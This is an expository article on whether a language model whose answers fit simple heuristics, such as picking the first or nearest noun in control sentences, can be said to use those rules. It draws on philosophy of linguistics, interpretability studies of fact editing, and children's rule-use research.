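# Describing Language-Model Outputs by Simple Heuristics Without Saying the Model Follows Them

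## What it means for outputs to fit a rule

Researchers who test large language models, which are computer programs that continue text, often find that the answers match a simple rule, such as "pick the first person named". Psychologists proposed some of these rules decades ago to explain mistakes that children make. Showing that a model uses the rule, as a child might, takes more evidence than the match alone. Linguists, philosophers and researchers who study the insides of neural networks have all worked on what that further evidence would be.

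### From probabilities to an answer

The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the units are tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words. To produce text, the program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes new probabilities for the next token.

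The same computation yields answers to questions. Suppose a researcher supplies this text, the prompt: "Avery told Casey to come. Question: Who came? Answer:". Every token in the model's vocabulary now has some probability of coming next, and the researcher compares two of them:

P("Casey" | prompt) and P("Avery" | prompt)

The name with the higher probability counts as the model's answer. Some researchers instead let the model write freely, then search its output for a name. Both methods yield a name, right or wrong, but no information about how the model arrived at its probabilities.

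### Three sentences

"Avery told Casey to come" has two verbs, but only "told" has a visible subject, "Avery". The reader has to work out who is supposed to come. Linguists call this a control sentence because a noun in the main clause "controls" the missing subject of the second verb.

Which noun performs the second action depends on the main verb. In "Avery told Casey to come", the person told, Casey, is the one who comes, which linguists call object control. Replacing "told" with "promised" makes the person promising, Avery, the one who comes, which they call subject control. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, chose this construction for tests in English, Chinese and German because, with "promised", the correct answer is the noun further from the second verb.

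Another example is the passive sentence "Casey was told by Avery to come". It means the same as the active version with "told", and Casey is still the one who is to come. The names have swapped places, so Casey is now the grammatical subject, but Casey is still the patient (the person acted on) and Avery is still the agent (the person acting).

A passive with "promised", such as "Casey was promised by Avery to come", would complete the set. *The Curious Case of Control* (Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme, 2022), which tested a range of language models on sentences of this kind, leaves it out because it is too ambiguous and may not be grammatical.

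### Three rules that get some of them right

Anyone who knows what "told" and "promised" require gets all three sentences right. A cruder rule can get some of them right without that knowledge. Consider three such rules:

- take the first noun in the sentence;
- take the nearest noun, meaning the one closest to "to come";
- take the patient, the person told or promised something.

Each is a heuristic, a simple rule that gives the right answer in many cases and predictable errors in others. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) did much to popularize the term. It described three shortcuts that people take when they estimate probabilities and quantities, which were usually effective but led to "systematic and predictable errors". Errors are useful for identifying a rule from the outside, because every rule worth considering gets the easy cases right.

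Psychologists often mean more than this by "heuristic". *Heuristic decision making* (Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier, 2011) defines heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Under that definition, anyone who attributes a language model's answer to a heuristic is making a claim about the process that produced it, which is the point in dispute.

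In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) studied questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They call a cue heuristic if a rule based on that cue alone disagrees with the correct rule for at least one possible input. "Pick the larger number" gives 110 cm, which is wrong. "Pick the larger unit" gives 1.2 m, which is right, but the same rule fails on 300 cm against 2 m. A heuristic in this sense is a mapping from questions to answers, so one can write it down and check it before running any model, and without assuming that anything uses it.

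Applied to the control sentences, the three rules give these predictions:

| | Avery told Casey to come | Casey was told by Avery to come | Avery promised Casey to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer** | Casey | Casey | Avery |
| **First noun** | Avery (wrong) | Casey (right) | Avery (right) |
| **Nearest noun** | Casey (right) | Avery (wrong) | Casey (wrong) |
| **Patient** | Casey (right) | Casey (right) | Casey (wrong) |

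Without the middle column, the nearest-noun rule and the patient rule have the same entries, "right, wrong", so no result on the two remaining sentences could tell them apart. Both rules pick out the same person in the active sentences because the patient comes directly before "to come". The passive moves the patient to the front of the sentence, so the rules pick out different people there.

The other columns matter just as much. Without the "promised" sentence, the patient rule gives the same answers as someone who knows how English control verbs work. Without the active "told" sentence, the same is true of the first-noun rule. A researcher who tested only two of the three sentences would always be left with two accounts that give the same answers, and in two of the three cases one of those accounts would be full competence.

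The three sentences don't distinguish "take the nearest noun" from "take the second noun", because both rules make the same predictions in every column. "Avery and Robin told Casey to come" would distinguish them, since the second noun is Robin and the nearest is Casey. But another rule could agree with the nearest-noun rule on all four sentences and differ on a fifth. Any finite set of answers fits more than one rule, a problem that the philosopher W. V. Quine raised in 1970 about the grammatical rules of human speakers.

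In practice, a researcher tests many sentences of each type, with different names and verbs, and gets a percentage correct for each column rather than a single "right" or "wrong". Guessing between two names would give about 50%. A rule that predicts "wrong" predicts a score near zero, so a score of 50% doesn't support it, and a score between the two fits it partially. Lu and colleagues report that Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, got 25% of subject-control questions right. That is well below guessing, in the direction the nearest-noun rule predicts, but the rule still mispredicts one answer in four.

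### Three claims about the same answers

Suppose, to keep things simple, that a system's answers match the first-noun row perfectly. Three claims about it are easy to confuse:

- The system *fits* the rule: its outputs are the ones the rule describes, whatever produces them.
- The system *tacitly uses* the rule: it has an internal causal structure that works as the rule says, without any statement of the rule.
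- The system *explicitly follows* the rule: it has a statement of the rule and produces its output by consulting that statement.

The division goes back to the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 distinguished mere conformity to a rule from tacit and explicit knowledge of it. Budding (2025) applies this distinction to language models in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* Philosophers dispute whether such a tacit state counts as "knowledge", as Budding acknowledges, and speaking of *use* avoids that dispute.

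Three imaginary machines illustrate the differences. The first is a list that stores the three test sentences with a name beside each. When given one of those sentences, it prints the name beside it. Its outputs fit the first-noun rule on those sentences, but that fit doesn't help predict what it will print for a sentence that isn't on the list, such as "Avery urged Casey to leave".

Another machine is a network in which one component carries whichever name came first to the output, regardless of the verb. The rule is not written anywhere in the network, but the component does what the rule describes. Budding, following Davies, calls such a component a causal common factor, a single mechanism that produces all the answers showing the pattern. Someone who says that a system tacitly uses the first-noun rule is therefore predicting its answers in untested cases. For example, when asked who is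 to leave in "Avery urged Casey to leave", the system should answer "Avery". They are also predicting how changes to the internals will affect the answers. If a researcher overwrites the component so that it carries the other name, the answers to all the sentences should switch together, whereas changing one entry in the list changes only one answer.

The last machine is a conventional program that stores the line "answer with the first person named", retrieves it for every question and applies it. Saying that the program explicitly follows this rule also predicts that changing "first" to "last" in the stored line should change the answers to match. The network with the name-carrying component has no such line to edit. Budding argues that neural networks in general lack explicit knowledge in this sense, because their learned weights determine how they process an input and they do not look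 up rules in a separate store. A rule that a user types into the prompt is a somewhat different case, because the prompt does contain a statement of the rule.

Testing a model on new sentences and changing its internals provide different kinds of evidence. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. Its answers may fit both a rule about pointy and floppy ears and a rule about slitted and round pupils. Its answer to a picture of a dog with floppy ears and slitted pupils would fit only one of them. That rule would still only describe the network's behavior, without identifying anything inside the network that makes the description apt. The same goes for Avery and Casey. If a model's answers keep matching the first-noun rule over thousands of new sentences, a stored list becomes a very implausible explanation. The model must then have some general mechanism,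 but that mechanism need not track which noun came first.

Much of the trouble comes from ordinary verbs like "follow" and "use", which describe what people do. A reader who learns that a model "follows the first-noun rule" may well picture someone with the rule in mind. This is a form of anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to something non-human. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) gives everyday examples from the field, such as calling a false answer a "hallucination" and describing a model with inconsistent answers as "confused".

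Definitions of anthropomorphism differ on whether it is always a mistake. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the word neutrally, for treating a system as if it had human-like capacities, whether or not its architecture or behavior warrants that. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use it for the tendency to ascribe such capacities without sufficient evidence. The neutral sense is more useful here, though the attribution becomes an error when the evidence does not support it. Saying that outputs fit a rule attributes nothing human to the model. Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme made only this claim, describing outputs by heuristics while disclaiming any suggestion that the models were "following" them. Of the three claims, explicit following is the closest to what a person does when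 applying a rule learned at school, so it is the easiest to assert on too little evidence.

Too much caution can also lead to error. Millière and Rathkopf use the term anthropocentric bias for denying a system a capacity because it fails, or succeeds, in a way that humans do not. In one of their examples, researchers trained small networks on modular addition, which is addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The networks formed a general mechanism that worked by the rule of addition, but for a while their outputs on new problems still fitted the rule badly because answers memorized earlier in training interfered with the mechanism. Similarly, a poor fit to the first-noun row would not, by itself, show that a language model contains no first-noun mechanism.

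## Philosophical accounts of following a rule

Linguists faced a version of this problem long before large language models existed. Fluent speakers of English produce sentences that fit the rules in a grammar book, but most can't state those rules. The linguist Noam Chomsky held that speakers know such rules unconsciously. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that this claim had a clear meaning, and much of the later work is an attempt to give it one.

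### Fitting and guiding

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one that draws on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed they were extensionally equivalent, meaning that they pick out exactly the same infinite set of well-formed sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the Latin-style grammar, boys at another learn it from Jespersen's, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. Quine called fitting "a matter of true description" and guiding "a matter of cause and effect".

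Both grammars also fit the speech of people who grew up speaking English. Quine counts a rule as guiding someone's behavior only if that person "knows the rule and can state it", so neither grammar guides these speakers, apart from a few rules they remember from school. His condition is close to what explicitly following a rule means here.

His problem is harder than telling "take the nearest noun" from "take the second noun". One extra sentence with three names in it is enough to distinguish those two rules. The Danish grammars agree on every possible sentence, so more sentences won't help. For control sentences, "take the first noun" and "start at the last noun, work backward, and answer with the noun you end on" are a similar pair. They give the same name for every sentence and differ only in their steps.

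Quine read Chomsky and his followers as believing in a condition midway between fitting a rule and being guided by it. On this view, when two grammars yield the same sentences, native speakers have one implicitly in mind and not the other, and the linguist's job is to find out which. Quine accepted that speakers can conform to a rule unconsciously, since falling bodies conform to the law of falling bodies. He also granted that speakers must have some general habit for building sentences, because nobody learns each sentence separately. But he doubted that they unconsciously prefer one of two equivalent grammars to the other.

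Quine wanted to know what evidence could reveal such a preference. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while an equivalent grammar divides it into A and BC. Asking native speakers which division is real doesn't help, because the question has no clear meaning until the investigator has a test for it. Quine thought it more promising to look at which transformations of the sentence, or inferences from it, speakers are disposed to make or accept. He allowed that such an inquiry might eventually convince him, if someone first made the criteria clear.

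If guiding is a matter of cause and effect, it isn't obvious why he requires the guided person to be able to state the rule, since causes operate whether or not anyone can describe them. A Danish boy might recite Jespersen perfectly and still speak from habit, so being able to state the rule isn't enough either. Many language models can also recite rules of grammar, and they raise the same difficulty. Reciting the rule is decent evidence of guidance for the schoolboys mainly because everyone knows how they learned English.

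### Chomsky's reply

Chomsky treated the choice between equivalent grammars as an ordinary scientific inference. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), he distinguished behavior that a posited rule explains from behavior that merely conforms to any number of conceivable rules. On his view, whether a speaker follows a rule depends on whether the rule belongs to the best explanation of what the speaker can do, not on whether the speaker is conscious of it.

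Evidence for that explanation can come from other languages. In *Knowledge of Language* (1986), Chomsky argued that facts about Japanese can bear on which grammar an English speaker has. Children everywhere start with the same inborn capacity for language, which limits the grammars they could acquire from hearing English. Facts about Japanese help show what that capacity is like. Two grammars that agree on every English sentence may still differ in whether a child could have acquired them.

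*Rules and Representations* (1980) adds a comparison with astronomy. Astronomers infer the reactions deep inside the sun from the light that leaves its surface. If someone accepts that their theory explains the light but asks whether the reactions have "physical reality", the astronomers can only point to the same evidence again. Chomsky thought it was equally confused to demand proof of a grammar's "psychological reality".

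The appeal to the best explanation deals well with the requirement that speakers be able to state their rules, but less well with the request for criteria, because it leaves open which observations would settle a given case. Philosophers still disagree about whether Chomsky answered the criticisms. King (2019), in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that he did, but argues that he did not. Slezak (2007) finds the same objection in Stephen Stich, John Searle and Michael Devitt, and is dismissive of its latest revival.

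Only some of the reply carries over to language models. The Japanese argument depends on an inborn capacity that all children share, whereas models differ in design and training data. Two models with the same design and different training might play a comparable role, but someone would have to show that they do. The comparison with the sun is also less apt. Researchers can read and change a network's internal states, which astronomers can't do with the sun, so they have less reason to stop at indirect evidence.

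Pullum points out in *Rules of Grammar* that people can obey or flout rules in the everyday sense, but can't violate a description such as a chemical analysis of canal water. In 1982, Saul Kripke asked what fact about a person could determine which rule they are following, including the right answers to sums they have never considered. Chomsky answered that the rules of an imaginary speaker, Jones, "entail nothing about what Jones ought to do". Pullum agrees with this, but holds that a grammar still defines what is correct, and that a brain state can't be correct or incorrect.

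A model might usually answer with the first noun and occasionally with the second. The second-noun answers are evidence against the first-noun rule if the rule describes what the model does, but they are only slips if the rule is a norm the model is trying to obey. A researcher who switches from the first reading to the second without saying so can protect a rule from any counterexample. To call an answer a slip, the researcher needs independent evidence of something that interfered, such as the memorized answers that researchers found in the modular-addition networks.

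### The chess program's queen

Computer scientists also attribute rules to machines casually. The philosopher Daniel Dennett reported that the designer of one chess program said of a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because one could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Although the rival program contained many explicit representations, none meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". Dennett's theory of the intentional stance defends such attributions by their predictive value, and he saw the program's tendency to bring its queen out early as an emergent property of its computations.

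Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, asked what facts about the machine could underlie the remark. He set aside the case where a program has a general rule about deploying its highest-rated piece, applies it early in the game, and so constructs the goal of deploying the queen. The goal would then be represented, though not in the program as written. He described three ways the pattern could arise without any representation of the goal. Each is illustrated below with a hypothetical model that picks the first noun.

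The pattern could come from the order of processing. Suppose the chess program considers its lowest-rated pieces first and looks at higher-rated ones only when it finds no acceptable move. Suppose also that its scoring routine favors aggressive moves, because its designer had the middle and end of the game in mind. Few opening moves are aggressive enough to score well, so the program gets to the queen much too soon, even though the order should hold the queen back. Cummins calls information of this kind control-implicit. His simpler example is a program for diagnosing faulty circuits that checks the capacitors only after verifying that the power supply works. Once the program reaches the capacitors, its state carries the information that the power supply works, even if that fact isn't recorded in its memory.

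For the nouns, a system could try the names in a sentence from left to right and stop at the first one that passes a plausibility test. If almost any person's name passes, the system will almost always answer with the first noun, even though nobody wrote a rule about first nouns. Modern language models don't process a prompt quite like this. They are transformers, networks that can process all the words of a prompt in parallel through a stack of layers, so the order of the layers would probably matter instead. An early layer might favor one name before later layers have combined the names with the verb "promised".

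The chess pattern could also come from the opponents' play. Suppose the program has poor tactics for controlling the center of the board, and good opponents exploit them in similar ways until it can protect its knights only by bringing out the queen. The opponents, if anyone, have the goal of getting the queen out. Cummins calls this domain-implicit information and compares it to driving directions. "Two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" may get a visitor to his house without stating where the house is, but the same directions lead somewhere else once the car moves.

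In a test of language models, the researcher's sentences are the domain. A model might pick whichever name is more common in its training text, and the researcher might happen to put that name first in every sentence. The answers would then fit the first-noun rule perfectly, but partly because of how the researcher ordered the names. Swapping the names would make the pattern disappear. This is the easiest of the three possibilities to rule out, since the researcher only has to run each sentence with the names in both orders.

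Finally, the program could contain the instruction "if it is early in the game then deploy the queen". The programmer presumably believed that this was good advice, but Cummins argues that the program merely executes it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing any rule about stretching. The program does represent the positions of the pieces, because it builds and uses a record of them. Cummins holds that knowledge or belief requires at least a representation that exists in the system while it runs, is available as a premise in reasoning, and can have evidence count for or against it. An instruction that the program only executes meets none of these conditions. Storing a copy of the program on a disk does not make the instruction something the program knows or believes, because a different piece of software, the interpreter, reads that copy.

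The counterpart here is the network in which one component carries the first name to the output. It executes the first-noun rule without representing it. Conventional programs can differ in the same way. One program may look up the line "answer with the first person named" in its memory and apply it, while another has the same line as an instruction in its code. Both would print the same answers, but only the first program explicitly follows a rule.

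Cummins adds an example in which having a rule leads to different behavior than having the knowledge behind it. An expert at repairing appliances goes straight from "it won't start" to checking the plug. A novice believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and has to infer that checking the plug is a good idea. Cummins expects the novice to be slower and to make different errors. Similarly, with control verbs, one system might have the bare rule "with 'promised', answer with the promiser", while another works out the answer from what a promise is. Given an invented verb defined as "to give someone your word", the system with the bare rule would have no rule to apply.

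### Davies's tacit knowledge

Cummins refused to call an executed rule knowledge, even tacit knowledge, but Davies was willing to under three constraints, which he set out in his 1990 paper on neural networks. Budding explains these constraints with a toy network that completes prompts about tourist attractions, such as "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to", with "Paris" or "Berlin".

*Semantic description* requires that the system's inputs and outputs represent something. Prompts about landmarks and names of cities meet this constraint easily.

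The main requirement, *causal systematicity*, is that when several input-output pairs share a pattern, one mechanism "operates as a causal common factor" in producing them all. In the toy network, every prompt about the Eiffel Tower would reach "Paris" through one shared process, and every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate would reach "Berlin" through another. A network that had memorized each prompt separately would have a separate route for each, so it would not meet the requirement. Systematicity is relative to a pattern, so a network can be systematic with respect to some patterns and not others.

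*Syntactic structure* links meaning to causes. "Syntactic" here refers to the physical properties of an input that determine its effects, not to grammar. Inputs of the same kind must share such a property so that each engages the common mechanism. In the toy network, this could be a single unit that is active whenever a prompt mentions the Eiffel Tower.

These constraints distinguish between the imaginary noun-pickers. The system that tries names from left to right has one mechanism behind all its first-noun answers, so it could qualify as tacitly using the first-noun rule even though its designer never thought of that rule. The system that picks the more common name doesn't qualify, because the single mechanism behind its answers corresponds to a different pattern.

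Budding holds that causal systematicity answers Quine, because changing a system's internals can show whether its answers share a mechanism or come from a list. Such tests are worse at telling two mechanisms apart. A system that takes the first noun directly and one that works backward to it would each use a single mechanism for all their answers, so disabling that mechanism would disturb every answer in either system. To tell the two systems apart, a researcher would have to intervene partway through the computation, when the backward system should be holding a later noun. Davies's constraints therefore meet Quine's demand only when researchers describe the rival mechanisms in enough detail to predict different results.

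Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations could not have tacit knowledge. In such a network, a word corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern shifts with context. For example, the pattern for "coffee" differs somewhat between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". So there may be no property that all inputs containing "coffee" share. If there is none, nothing ensures that these inputs all engage the same mechanism, which causal systematicity requires.

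### Budding's case for language models

Budding replies that the shared property need not be identical across inputs. Language models convert words into embeddings, long lists of numbers that are similar for words with similar meanings. If inputs with similar meanings have similar embeddings, the network can treat them alike, and this similarity serves the purpose for which Davies required an identical property.

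The architecture may support this case more than that argument suggests. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer assigns a token the same list of numbers wherever it appears, and context changes the representation only afterward, so "coffee" starts with the same numbers in both phrases. Sentences that mean the same but use different words don't share this starting point, so for them the argument depends on what later layers do. Closeness makes shared processing possible but doesn't guarantee it, so whether a given model processes similar inputs through a common mechanism is an empirical question.

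Budding cites as evidence a 2022 experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They first looked for where a model stores a fact. They gave it a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", corrupted its internal activations until it no longer predicted "Paris", and then restored activations piece by piece to see which ones brought back the right answer. The important ones included activations in the multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, of the middle layers. The researchers hypothesized that these blocks of the network work like a lookup, taking in a pattern for the subject and outputting stored properties of that subject.

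They then edited the fact by calculating and applying a change to the weights of one MLP that would make the pattern for "Eiffel Tower" bring up "Rome", and tested the altered model on other prompts. If the edit had reached a common mechanism, paraphrases of the original prompt should now yield "Rome", and prompts about other things should yield the same answers as before. Both predictions largely held. Budding concludes that the MLP functions as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence compelling but preliminary. The evidence comes from two early models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

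Follow-up studies support only part of this. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits at other locations worked about as well as edits at the places the restoring procedure had picked out. Budding discusses this result as a reason to doubt that the procedure reliably finds the common factor. The result also weakens what can be inferred from a successful edit. If edits work in many places, success at one of them shows that a change there can override the old answer, but not that the old answer came from there.

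Other researchers tested whether models also change their answers to questions that depend on an edited fact. In *MQuAKE* (2023), Zexuan Zhong and colleagues tested several editing methods, including the one from Meng's group, with questions that combine facts. If an edit gives Britain a new prime minister, for example, the answer to "Who is married to the British prime minister?" should change too. The edited models usually recalled the new fact but mostly failed on the combined questions. Roi Cohen and colleagues reported similar failures the same year in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. These failures count against the idea that the edit reached a single store that the model relies on for every use of the fact. They don't refute the claim that paraphrases of a fact share a mechanism, because Davies's test applies to one pattern at a time and paraphrases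 are a narrow pattern.

A heuristic also differs from a fact about the Eiffel Tower. Prompts about the tower all concern the same thing, while "Avery told Casey to come" and "Morgan urged Robin to leave" have little in common except their form. A common first-noun mechanism would have to respond to the position of a name rather than to similarity of meaning. Transformers have information about position, so they could have such a mechanism, but the fact-editing results aren't evidence that they do. Finding out would require running the corresponding experiment on control sentences like these.

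### Why a list explains too little

One argument against counting a list as using the rule, even if it produces the right outputs, goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn's 1988 critique of neural networks as models of the mind. People who understand "John saw Mary" also understand "Mary saw John". Abilities come in related groups like this, a property called systematicity, and a theory of the mind should explain why.

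Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, reduce the argument to a tiny language with two names, *a* and *b*, one relation, *R*, and four sentences: *aRa*, *aRb*, *bRa* and *bRb*. A machine could store the sentences as a list, which may be the most efficient design for so small a language. But suppose that every mind that speaks the language has exactly these four sentences. A list doesn't explain this, because deleting *bRa* would still leave a valid list. Treating each sentence as a combination of a name, a relation and a name does explain it, because anything that can build *aRb* from those parts has what it needs to build *bRa*.

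Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, dismiss "storing all the pairs that define a function" as an inappropriate trick. They favor a machine whose operations depend on the structure of its symbols. Such a machine can infer "Mary went to the store" from "John went to the store and Mary went to the store" because the conclusion is part of the premise, and the same operation works for nearly any two sentences joined by "and".

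For control sentences, the argument concerns answers that vary together. Suppose that a system answers "Avery" to "Avery told Casey to come" and "Casey" to "Casey told Avery to come". A list of answers would have a separate entry for each sentence, and either entry could have been different. A component that copies the first name to the output would explain both answers, as well as the answers for names that nobody has tried. The philosopher Gareth Evans made a related point about human speakers. If someone's understanding of many sentences depends on a single piece of knowledge about the name *a*, then losing that knowledge should damage their understanding of all the sentences containing *a* at once, and learning the name should let them understand many new sentences at once. Such observations are the kind of evidence that Quine asked for, because they go beyond which sentences a person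 accepts.

The argument doesn't show that neural networks are lists. Goodale and Mascarenhas stress that Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could behave systematically. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that the general design of neural networks doesn't explain this systematicity, since the same design could also produce a network that handles *aRb* but not *bRa*. A specific mechanism found inside a trained network might explain that network's systematicity.

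A model that does well on a standard test can fail on slightly different problems. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a transformer that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained to interpret made-up words as rows of colored discs. One word might mean a red disc, and another might mean "repeat what came before three times". Lake and Baroni had presented the model's success as an answer to the 1988 challenge. In the new tests, the model did poorly on rules only slightly different from those in its training, and behaved unsystematically even on many problems of the familiar kind. This was a specialized network, so the result is weak evidence about how today's large models would do. But it shows that a rule that fits a model's answers on one set of test items may be far from fitting them in general.

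### What each account would count as evidence

If a model answered thousands of control sentences with the first noun, and every pair of names appeared in both orders, this would establish for Quine that the first-noun rule fits the model's answers. For the rule to guide the model, a statement of the rule would have to play a part in producing those answers. Anyone who claimed something between fitting and guiding would have to name, in advance, an observation for which the first-noun rule and an equivalent rule make different predictions.

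Chomsky's standard allows more kinds of evidence but is broader in scope, because the rule would have to belong to the best overall theory of the model. Any evidence could bear on that, including how the pattern emerged during training and whether similar models develop it.

Cummins's analysis focuses on where the pattern comes from. Swapping the names has already ruled out one source in the test materials, but others could remain, such as a habit of always putting the more important person first. Changing the order of processing, where possible, would test another source. To show that the model *knows* the rule, a researcher would need to find a representation of the rule that the model uses as a premise and that contrary evidence can revise.

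Davies and Budding would look for a component that, when altered, changes the first-noun answers together and leaves unrelated answers unchanged. By Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the component should also account for the whole family of answers, including answers to sentences with new names.

If a researcher finds such a component, then on Davies's account, as amended by Budding, the model tacitly uses the first-noun rule. Cummins could accept every measurement and still say that the model executes the rule without knowing it, but this disagreement is more about the word "knowledge" than about the network. Quine's question would remain open until someone also checked whether the component takes the first noun directly or works backward to it.

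## Rules inferred from children's answers

Psychologists who say that children use a rule infer this from the children's answers, and sometimes from other behavior such as explanations and response times. They cannot overwrite part of a child's brain to see which answers change together. When a language model makes the same mistakes as a child, the claim that the child uses a rule may itself be uncertain.

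### Telling and promising

In the late 1960s the linguist Carol Chomsky tested 40 children between the ages of five and ten. After checking that each child knew what a promise was, she gave the child two toy figures and a sentence such as "Bozo promises Donald to do a somersault", and asked the child to make the right figure do it. Many children picked Donald, although they had no trouble with "Bozo tells Donald to do a somersault". In *The Acquisition of Syntax in Children from 5 to 10* (1969), she proposed that these children were following the Minimal Distance Principle, another name for the nearest-noun rule.

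She also described an order of development. Some children got every "tell" sentence right and every "promise" sentence wrong. Others made mistakes with both verbs, as if they had noticed that the rule had exceptions but not which verbs they were. A later group made mistakes only with "promise", and the most advanced children made none.

Becker's *Learning the “tough” constructions* describes another of Chomsky's tasks, in which she asked children about a blindfolded doll, "Is the doll easy to see or hard to see?" Many answered "hard to see". When she asked them to make the doll easy to see, they took off the blindfold. They had understood the question as asking whether the doll could see. The follow-up request is informative because a child who understood the question could also have answered "hard to see" if they thought the doll was badly placed.

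Richard Cromer (1970) studied the same construction with children of about five to seven, using two puppets, a wolf and a duck. When told that the wolf was "easy to bite", the younger children tended to make the wolf do the biting, as they correctly did for "happy to bite". Stengel-Eskin and Van Durme cite the study as evidence for the nearest-noun rule, but it is weak evidence. "The wolf is easy to bite" contains only one noun, so a first-noun rule would produce the same mistake.

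Michael Maratsos (1974) tested whether children choose a noun by its distance or its role by giving preschoolers passives such as "The bear was told by the dog to get in the water". The dog is nearer to "to get", but children who understood passives in general correctly chose the bear as the one who should get in. Maratsos concluded that children pick whoever is told or promised something. This rule, the patient rule, also accounts for the mistakes with "promise".

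The passives are strong evidence against the nearest-noun rule but weaker evidence that children use the patient rule. A child who has the adult grammar of control but has wrongly learned that "promise" works like "tell" would give the same answers as one who always picks the patient. Chomsky's middle group offers some evidence against this explanation, since correcting a mistake about "promise" shouldn't cause new mistakes with "tell". But a child who is unsure which verbs are exceptions might make those mistakes under either explanation. An invented verb meaning "to give someone your word" would be a better test, because only the patient rule predicts a wrong answer from a child who understands the definition.

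Later researchers accepted the finding but disagreed about its cause. Sherman and Lust (1993), in *Children are in control*, tested comprehension and production in 108 children aged three to eight. They again found that children learn "promise" late, but argued that principles of universal grammar, the inborn knowledge of language that Noam Chomsky proposed, apply throughout development. McDaniel (1993), in *A Reply to "Children Are in Control"*, objected that Sherman and Lust had misinterpreted a rival account of children's first grammar.

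Distance may still matter in other sentences. In "Avery told Casey that leaving early was a mistake", the grammar doesn't determine who left early, so the reader has to rely on context. Mulhall (2015), in *Acquisition of advanced syntax and primary pragmatics*, gave 60 children and 12 adults picture-selection tasks that included sentences with this ambiguity. Both groups at first preferred the object (Casey in the example). When the preceding text made the subject the topic, adults switched to the subject more readily than children did. Mulhall thinks children were slower to switch because the object is nearer. But in an active sentence the object is also the person spoken to, so the patient rule could explain the same preference.

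### Four rules for a balance scale

The psychologist Robert Siegler made the inference from answers to rules much more systematic. In *Three Aspects of Cognitive Development* (1976), he used a scale with four evenly spaced pegs on each arm. The experimenter put weights on the pegs while holding the arms still, and the child predicted which side would go down, or whether the scale would balance. Siegler proposed four rules:

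- Rule I: the side with more weight goes down, and equal weights balance.
- Rule II: the same, except that when the weights are equal, the side with its weights farther out goes down.
- Rule III: consider weight and distance every time, and guess when they point to different sides.
- Rule IV: multiply weight by distance on each side and compare the results.

He then chose six types of problem on which the rules diverge. The examples below have one stack of weights on each arm, with pegs numbered outward from the center.

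| Problem type | Left arm | Right arm | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV (correct) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance | 2 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 2 | balance | balance | balance | balance |
| Weight | 3 weights, peg 2 | 1 weight, peg 2 | left | left | left | left |
| Distance | 2 weights, peg 1 | 2 weights, peg 3 | balance | right | right | right |
| Conflict, heavier side falls | 4 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | left |
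| Conflict, farther side falls | 3 weights, peg 1 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | right |
| Conflict, scale balances | 3 weights, peg 2 | 2 weights, peg 3 | left | left | guess | balance |

Children who advance from Rule II to Rule III should get worse at the problems in the fourth row, because they give up a rule that happens to work there and start guessing. Siegler found that older children did do worse on them. The general claim that children improve with age doesn't predict this.

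Each child answered 30 problems. Siegler assigned a child to Rule I, II or IV if at least 26 answers matched that rule, with some further conditions. The chance of matching a given rule that often by guessing among the three possible answers is about two in a billion. Because Rule III predicts guessing, a child qualified for it by doing well on the simple problems and showing no other rule's pattern on the conflict problems. Of the 120 participants, aged 5 to 17, 107 fitted one of the four rules.

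The criterion is good at excluding guesses, but it can't exclude a rule that nobody has thought of. Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson argued in 1982 that the method could misclassify children who combine weight and distance in some other way. For example, a child could add the two numbers instead of multiplying them. Adding gives the correct answer in all six rows of the table, so the child would look like a user of Rule IV. A problem with three weights on the left at peg 2 and one on the right at peg 4 would distinguish the two rules. The left side goes down because the products are 6 and 4, but a child who adds would get 5 on both sides and predict balance. The residual criterion for Rule III is even more open to this objection, because a child with an unlisted rule may look like a guesser.

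Researchers replied with further evidence. Siegler had asked children how they made their predictions, and their explanations mostly agreed with the rules assigned to them. This supports the rule account, though a child can make up an explanation after answering. Han van der Maas and Brenda Jansen (2003) looked at response times, which don't depend on what children can put into words. Someone using Rule II has to check distance only when the weights are equal, so they should take longer on those problems. The times broadly supported the rule account, with some modifications.

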